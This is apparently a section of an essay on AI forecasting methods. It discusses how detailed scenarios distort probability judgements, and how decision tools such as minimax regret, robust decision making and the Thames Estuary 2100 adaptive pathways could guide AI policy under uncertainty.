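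A detailed story tends to raise a reader's estimate of an event's probability, whether that estimate was too low or too high. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a rapid acceleration in AI research. A story that moves a reader from 1% to 8% makes her estimate more accurate, but one that moves her to 40% makes it far too high. She can't tell which has happened from how convincing she found the story.

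Writing a vivid story does not always make someone expect its events too soon. Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a story about rapidly accelerating AI research, but METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a larger speed-up than he had expected. One case proves little, especially since he, unlike most readers, had a quantitative model to rely on.

Writing a story can also reveal contradictions between forecasts that seem reasonable separately. A forecaster might expect AI to automate research in 2028, believe that this will take ten times today's computing power, and expect the necessary data centres to open in 2031. She could publish these forecasts in separate tables without noticing the contradiction, but to write a story about 2028 she would have to explain where the computing power came from. Larsen and colleagues give a similar reason for testing policy proposals with scenarios.

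A story without contradictions can still be very unlikely. A novelist, for example, can invent a consistent account of a lottery win. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about lawyers, who can make a case more convincing by guessing at a motive, although each guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. Checking a forecast for contradictions can reveal a good reason to revise it, but gives only a weak reason to believe it if none are found.

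### Remedies and their evidence

The best-tested remedy is to ask people about the parts of a story before the whole. In one version of the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages, and 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 31% when they first asked what percentage of the men were over 55. In another version, they instead described a survey of 100 men and asked how many fitted each description, and the error rate fell to 25%.

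According to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, such as numbers of people, instead of probabilities. The health survey only partly supports him, because a quarter of the students still made the mistake when asked for numbers of people. AI forecasts are also harder to express as frequencies, because forecasters have no observed futures to count. A forecaster can still imagine 100 futures that all start from today, then estimate in how many of them AI research speeds up threefold by 2029, and in how many of those the speedup happens in the way the story describes.

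Explaining the rule helps less when the description is vivid. In a problem about rolls of a die, 76% of the students chose the correct argument when they saw it beside a tempting wrong one. A similar argument was much less effective for the paper's best-known example, a fictional woman called Linda whose description makes her sound like a feminist. Most people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". When Tversky and Kahneman removed the description and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. A warning at the front of a long AI scenario may therefore do little to correct its readers' judgements of probability.

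Stating a scenario's conditions lets readers check whether its probabilities are consistent. In METR's pilot study, superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance, and an 18% chance if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Someone who accepts both figures can't give that condition more than a 44% chance, because 18% of anything higher would exceed 8%. If she gives it a 30% chance, the chance of both the condition and the acceleration is 5.4%. A reader who remembered only the 18% would overestimate the chance of the acceleration by more than a factor of two.

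According to support theory, several contrasting stories should also help, because a detailed alternative lowers the judged probability of the original, but readers need to judge the stories together. A reader who considers the three invented storylines for automated research separately might give the fizzle 40%, the compute limit 40% and the runaway 35%. These add up to 115%, with nothing left for futures that fit none of the stories. If she has to divide 100 points between the three stories and "something else", she will notice the problem and her total will be correct. Her division could still be poor if, for example, she is misled by seeing three stories about fast progress and only one about slow progress.

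A forecaster who can defend a probability should attach it to a range of outcomes, since an exact sequence of events has almost no chance of coming true. Morgan makes this point about emissions scenarios. Each scenario is a single line through a space of possible futures, so it has a probability of zero, though a region around it can have a meaningful probability. For an AI storyline, the region might be every future in which software efficiency grows a thousandfold within four years of AI taking over research, whatever the companies do.

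There is less evidence for publishing a probability beside a story than for asking better questions. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making observes that many users soon drop a forecast's caveats, as happened with the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. The probability should therefore at least appear next to the story's title.

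## Choosing between a bound and a storyline by the decision at stake

Two planners can accept the same evidence about AI and still need different kinds of forecast if one can correct a mistake next year and the other is building something that has to last for decades. A forecaster can use the ladder of forms described earlier to find the most precise statement she can justify, but not to tell whether that statement will help anyone make a decision.

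### What different users need

Hinkel, Church and colleagues (2019), in *Meeting User Needs for Sea Level Rise Information*, worked backward from coastal decisions to the information each one requires. They thought that if planners were simply asked what they wanted, biases might lead them to ask for the wrong thing.

The two features of a decision that matter most in their account are how far ahead it reaches and how much uncertainty the user will accept. Fresh sand on an eroding beach lasts a decade or two, a dike lasts 30 to 100 years, and the site of a nuclear power station matters for more than a century. Users usually accept less uncertainty when more people and property are at risk. The AI examples in this table are illustrations.

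| The user's situation | What Hinkel and colleagues recommend | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is short-term and the user accepts some uncertainty | A probability distribution | A firm buying AI subscriptions for next year |
| The decision is long-term | High-end and low-end scenarios | A ministry planning university places |
| The user accepts almost no uncertainty | Ideally an upper bound | A team protecting AI models against theft |
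| The user can change the plan later | "Learning scenarios", which describe what people may know by a future date | A legislature passing a law that it will review in two years |

Scientists can't give the most cautious users the upper bound they want. Sea level can't rise 80 metres by 2100 because the land doesn't hold enough ice, but coastal planners can't use that figure. Hinkel and colleagues don't accept the two-metre limit from the glacier-speed calculation as a true bound, since a larger rise would break no physical law. They instead recommend a high-end scenario whose height depends on how much uncertainty the user tolerates. Someone who tolerates a lot can use the top of the IPCC's "likely" range for very high emissions. Someone who tolerates very little should also consider the 95th percentile of studies based on the disputed model of collapsing ice cliffs, in which Hinkel and colleagues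 have very low confidence. Scientists judge how much confidence each study deserves, but users decide how much risk to take, so two users can reasonably plan for different heights based on the same research.

Hinkel and colleagues consider a single probability distribution for sea level defensible only until some time between 2030 and 2050, depending on the place, because after that sea level depends too much on future emissions. They exclude places where the land may sink or shift unpredictably. For automated AI research, the equivalent period may be much shorter. In the growth equation used earlier, the results for weak and strong feedback are close after one year but far apart after three. A forecaster might therefore defend a single distribution for a decision whose consequences last one year, but not for one whose consequences last three.

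Learning scenarios are hard to write because the forecaster has to estimate today how much people will have learned by, say, 2050. Hinkel and colleagues found only a few studies that had tried, mostly with improvised assumptions. One assumed that planners in 2040 would either know exactly which path sea-level rise was following or know no more than they do now.

### An invented example with three options

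An agency is deciding how to prepare for powerful AI, which may come early (before the end of 2029) or late. It can act now, wait for a signpost (an observable event, chosen in advance, that triggers a planned action), or do nothing. The costs include the preparations and any damage.

| Option | Cost if AI comes early | Cost if AI comes late | Average cost if the chance of early arrival is p |
|---|---|---|---|
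| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for a signpost | 44 | 4 | 4 + 40p |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100p |

Doing nothing has the lowest average cost if p is below 6.7%, the point where 100p equals 4 + 40p. Waiting has the lowest average cost if p is between 6.7% and 15%, and acting now does if p is above 15%.

The agency doesn't need an exact value of p to choose. If it has good evidence that p is at most 5%, it can do nothing, so an upper bound is all the forecast it needs. If p lies between 8% and 12%, it should wait. A range of 20% to 60% is ten times as wide but just as useful, because acting now is cheapest throughout that range. The invented forecast from earlier, which put the chance of a milestone by the end of 2028 at 5% to 30%, would not help this agency, because it covers parts of all three bands.

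An upper bound on AI progress does not by itself reduce p, the probability of early arrival, to zero, because one of its premises may be false. If the bound rules out early arrival whenever its premises hold, p is at most the chance that at least one premise is false. An agency that puts this chance at 5% can choose to do nothing. An agency that puts it at 12% can rule out acting now, but still has to choose between waiting and doing nothing. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake exceeded the official maximum for that area, which is a reason to be slow to accept a figure as low as 5%.

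Average cost is also a poor guide for a user who could not survive the worst outcome. Hinkel and colleagues describe a cost-benefit analysis that favours a dike high enough for a flood expected once in 1,000 years. A country may still find the damage from a once-in-10,000-years flood unacceptable and want a higher dike than the averages justify. If a cost of 100 would destroy the agency or the thing it protects, a p of 5% is not enough reason to do nothing.

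### When nobody can defend a probability

An agency with no defensible value for p can use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of whichever option would have been best in the same circumstances. If AI comes early, acting now is best, so waiting has a regret of 34 and doing nothing a regret of 90. If AI comes late, doing nothing is best, so acting now has a regret of 10 and waiting a regret of 4. The agency would therefore choose acting now, whose largest regret is 10, compared with 34 for waiting and 90 for doing nothing.

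The rule does not depend on how likely each case is. It would favour acting now even if everyone agreed that early arrival had a one-in-a-million chance, so an agency with a credible upper bound on p should use the bound instead. Bayesians would add that an agency following the rule acts as though p were at least 15%, and should check whether it believes this.

The choice also depends heavily on the costs. If acting now cost 40 instead of 10, the largest regrets would be 40 for acting now, 4 for waiting and 60 for doing nothing, so the agency should wait. Waiting becomes the better choice once acting now costs more than 22. People who agree about the dates may therefore still disagree about whether to prepare for AI, because they estimate the cost of preparing differently.

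### Robust decision making

Real planning involves more than three options and two possible futures. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues helped develop, is a procedure for such cases. The analyst uses a computer to test a plan in many possible futures, then works out what the futures in which it fails have in common. A description of those shared features becomes a scenario. The planners revise the plan to deal with it, and the analyst tests the new version.

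As a very small example, suppose an agency needs four years to prepare once AI takes over a company's research, and the danger becomes acute when the software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start. The table uses the growth equation to show how many years the software takes to reach that point for three starting growth rates (g₀) and three feedback strengths (s).

| Starting growth rate | s = −0.2 | s = 0 | s = 0.2 |
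|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 29.8 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| 1 a year | 14.9 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 2 a year | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The four-year plan fails in three of the nine futures. In those three, growth starts at a rate of at least 1 and feedback is not negative. The analyst can now write a storyline about a company that already improves quickly and does not run short of ideas. This storyline is useful, not just gripping, because it describes the conditions under which the plan would fail. Shortening the plan to three years would leave only one future in which it fails, the one where the starting rate is 2 and s is 0.2.

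Three failures out of nine combinations do not mean a one-in-three chance of failure, because the analyst chose the combinations and could have produced more failures by including more fast ones. But she no longer needs a probability for every future. She only has to judge whether the failures are likely enough to justify the cost of a faster plan, which is the same sort of question as whether p exceeds 15%.

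The analyst must also decide what counts as success. Hinkel and colleagues list several measures, including cost, regret, safety margins and how easily a decision can be reversed, and different measures can favour different plans. The computer also can't find a failure that the model leaves out. No future in the table includes a theft of the company's software or a ban on its research.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

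A planner who can act in stages doesn't have to choose one plan for every future. Kwakkel, in *Supporting decision making under deep uncertainty*, explains that Dutch planners had to redo their analysis for each new set of scenarios because the right time to build something depended on the scenario. The alternative is to identify the conditions under which an action stops working, which Kwakkel calls its tipping point, and the actions that could replace it.

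For example, a hypothetical sea wall might be adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre. If the sea rose 5 millimetres a year, the wall would last 100 years, and at 10 millimetres a year it would last 50. A new sea-level forecast would change when the town needs a better defence, but not which defences it could build. An adaptation pathway is a sequence of actions, such as building each defence, with the conditions for moving from one to the next.

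The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, applied this idea to flood defences in and around London. Its planners used an extreme sea-level scenario, known as H++, to check that they would still have workable options if the sea rose far more than they expected, but they did not build for it straight away. Hinkel and colleagues note that researchers used the two-metre limit from the glacier-speed calculation to help develop the H++ range. The figure was therefore useful as a high-end estimate even though it was not a true upper bound.

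Officials decide when to act by checking signposts every five years, such as the condition of the defences, the number of people and homes in the estuary, and the rate of sea-level rise, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. They update the whole plan every ten years. The review published in 2021 found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster.

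The first full update, in 2023, moved several deadlines. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists them:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or improve the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |

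The upstream defences affect how long the barrier will last. As the sea rises, operators have to close the barrier more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let them leave it open during more high tides, as the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains.

The new system has to be working by 2070, and the agency now schedules the decision 30 years before that, instead of 20, to allow enough time for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream upgrades from 5 years to 10 to 15 years. A deadline can therefore move because people learn that projects take longer than they assumed, even if their sea-level forecast stays the same.

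Keeping options open also proved useful. The 2012 plan favoured two choices, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the options' costs and benefits were much closer together, so the Environment Agency kept all of them. But the plan's hardest test will be whether a government makes an expensive decision on time in 2040. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* now puts the plan's cost from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, around 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and the faster deterioration of the defences.

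Waiting also has disadvantages. Hinkel and colleagues point out that flexible defences are often more expensive, as when engineers build a low dike on foundations strong enough for a high one. The risk of flooding also grows while planners wait. Waiting is worthwhile only if what they learn outweighs the added expense and flood risk.

For AI, this depends mainly on whether a warning would come in time. In the invented example, waiting leads to a loss of 44 if AI comes early. That figure could be a weighted average of a 70% chance that the signpost appears in time, with a loss of 20, and a 30% chance that it appears too late, with a loss of 100. The table shows how the case for waiting changes with the signpost's reliability.

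| Chance of a timely warning | Waiting is cheapest if the chance of early arrival is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% to 37.5% |
| 70% | 6.7% to 15% |
| 50% | 9.1% to 10.7% |
| Below 45% | Never cheapest |

If AI research is likely to accelerate too quickly for a warning to come in time, the agency should either act now or do nothing, depending on p, rather than wait as a compromise.

### Applications to AI policy

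Published applications of these methods to AI policy seem to be scarce. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small group of experts in 2020 what AI forecasting research should prioritise, making forecasts guide action was already among the top answers. The closest recent attempt is by Sarma and colleagues, who sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives, but they do this by argument rather than by testing plans in thousands of simulated futures.

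In their view, a government should invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and international forums whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if transformative AI comes soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense mainly if it comes late. Officials who choose either policy should state the date they assume and plan to reconsider it.

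Many people argue that a government should prepare for early AI because being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this but warn that it could justify almost any spending on safety. The harms of regulating too early are easy to overlook, because rules can favour large companies over new ones and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Such harms could also be missing from the invented example, where the figure of 10 for acting now looks small beside 100. If they raised that figure above 22, minimax regret would no longer favour acting now.

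Sarma and colleagues apply the argument most firmly to security. They want security policies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too early. Help for workers can wait for signs of trouble in the job market, but governments would have to create retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance in advance and expand them later, because they take years to set up.

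They are more cautious about signposts that trigger an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to remain difficult for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has reached them. Cotra and Anthropic, for example, disagree over whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

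This is a good objection to triggers that fix every detail of the response, but without any commitment, officials could explain away each warning. A better rule might require an agency to publish the evidence and make a decision by a certain date, without fixing in advance what it decides. The Thames plan does roughly this for the barrier. Preparations that take a few months and do little harm if the alarm is false could still start automatically.

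Even good triggers may fail if AI advances very quickly. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the institutions they recommend would not be ready in time. They suggest starting immediately with the measures governments can carry out fastest. They also think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s.

### Turning scenarios into questions

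A storyline has no probability, and a long-range forecast may take decades to check. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021, first published 2020) propose addressing both problems by combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners write several plausible futures, and forecasters then estimate the chances of nearer events that would show which one is unfolding. Good Judgment's piece of the same title quotes their hope that policymakers would get "regular updates as to which one is likely to emerge". Good Judgment sells forecasts of this kind, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the method works.

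Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, set out a procedure developed by RAND and Metaculus:

1. The organisers agree on the topic, the period and the people who will use the results.
2. They write scenarios and break each one down into its causes and the observable signs of those causes.
3. They turn the signs into questions with definite answers, and keep those whose answers would be most useful.
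4. Forecasters give probabilities and reasons, which the organisers use to revise the scenarios. A surprising answer prompts them to check their assumptions.
5. They brief policymakers and repeat the process in time for the next round of planning.

They illustrate it with a set of questions about how AI might change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. The example shows how to divide up a topic, but not whether doing so led anyone to a better decision.

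The third step matters most because many interesting questions about AI are not useful. Suppose the agency with three options puts the chance of early arrival at 20%, which favours acting now, and can ask one question before it commits. The answer to question A has an 80% chance of being yes if AI is coming early and a 10% chance if it is not. For question B, the chances are 60% and 50%.

| Question and answer | Chance of early arrival afterwards | Cheapest option |
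|---|---|---|
| A, yes | 67% | Act now |
| A, no | 5.3% | Do nothing |
| B, yes | 23% | Act now |
| B, no | 17% | Act now |

The answer to question B is worth nothing to this agency, because it would act now whatever the answer. Knowing the answer to question A cuts the agency's average cost from 10 to about 6.4, so it should be willing to spend up to about 3.6 on that answer, as long as it comes soon enough. An agency with different costs might find question B useful.

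The best evidence for the forecasting half of this method comes from short-range questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasters in the tournament that made Tetlock's team well known mostly predicted events between a month and a year away. Planners have good reason to trust skilled forecasters on whether a company will announce some result by next summer. But Sarma and colleagues warn that people who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. The forecasters' record also provides little evidence for the figures that link the short questions to the long ones, such as the 80% and 10% for question A. Somebody has to judge those figures, and if they are wrong, an accurate answer to the short question can still lead to the wrong plan.

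### A sample statement for automated research

A forecaster can give a bound, a storyline and signposts in one statement. The invented example below is for a security agency that will finish protecting a company's AI models at the end of 2029. The forecaster thinks theft would become acutely dangerous once the company's software is 1,000 times as efficient as it was on 1 January 2027. The agency also has a set of emergency measures that take nine months.

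> Suppose the company's software efficiency is growing no more than fivefold a year at the start of 2027, and better AI does not raise that rate. Efficiency will then be at most 125 times its starting level at the end of 2029, and it will not reach 1,000 times before April 2031. We cannot defend a probability that both conditions will hold. The bound leaves out the possibility that AI research speeds itself up. In that case, AI researchers learn what they need from small experiments, so they don't have to wait for new chips, and each better system finds the next improvement sooner. The first fivefold gain takes ten months, the second seven and the third five. The company keeps its best models for its own research, so outsiders notice little. If the feedback strength is 0.2, efficiency reaches 1,000 times its starting level in late April 2029, eight months before the protections are ready.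 The company will report its software efficiency to the agency, which will respond to what it reports.

| Date | Reading | The agency's response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Efficiency is growing more than fivefold a year | Withdraw the bound and calculate a new one |
| 31 December 2027 | More than 6 times the starting level | Order an independent check and prepare the emergency measures |
| 30 April 2028 | More than 12 times the starting level | Start the emergency measures |

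The forecaster chose the dates by working backward from the danger. In the storyline, the agency must start its emergency measures by late July 2028 to finish before late April 2029. The April 2028 reading leaves three months for delays. By then the level is at most 8.5 under the bound and about 16 in the storyline, so a threshold of 12 separates them fairly well. At the end of 2027 the figures are only 5 and 7, and measurement error could easily hide the difference, so the earlier reading leads to a check and not to the full response.

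The bound and the storyline also need to appear together. Someone who saw only the first paragraph could mistake 125 times for the maximum, as readers did with the IPCC's figure of 0.59 metres.

The readings would be hard to get. Outsiders can't observe software efficiency, so the agency would need at least the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic. It would also have to correct for extra chips and staff, because these could push a reading past its threshold without any feedback. The agency would then take emergency measures unnecessarily, though perhaps without doing much harm.

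Stronger feedback is a more serious problem. If s were 0.4 instead of 0.2, efficiency would reach 1,000 times its starting level in mid-June 2028. The reading at the end of 2027 would be about 13, well above its threshold, but the agency would then have less than six months to complete measures that take nine months. To be ready in time, it would have to start by mid-September 2027, when efficiency would be about 4.5 times its starting level, above the bound of 3.1. Monthly readings might reveal that difference. If not, the agency would have to start the emergency measures before a clear warning, or find measures that take less than six months.
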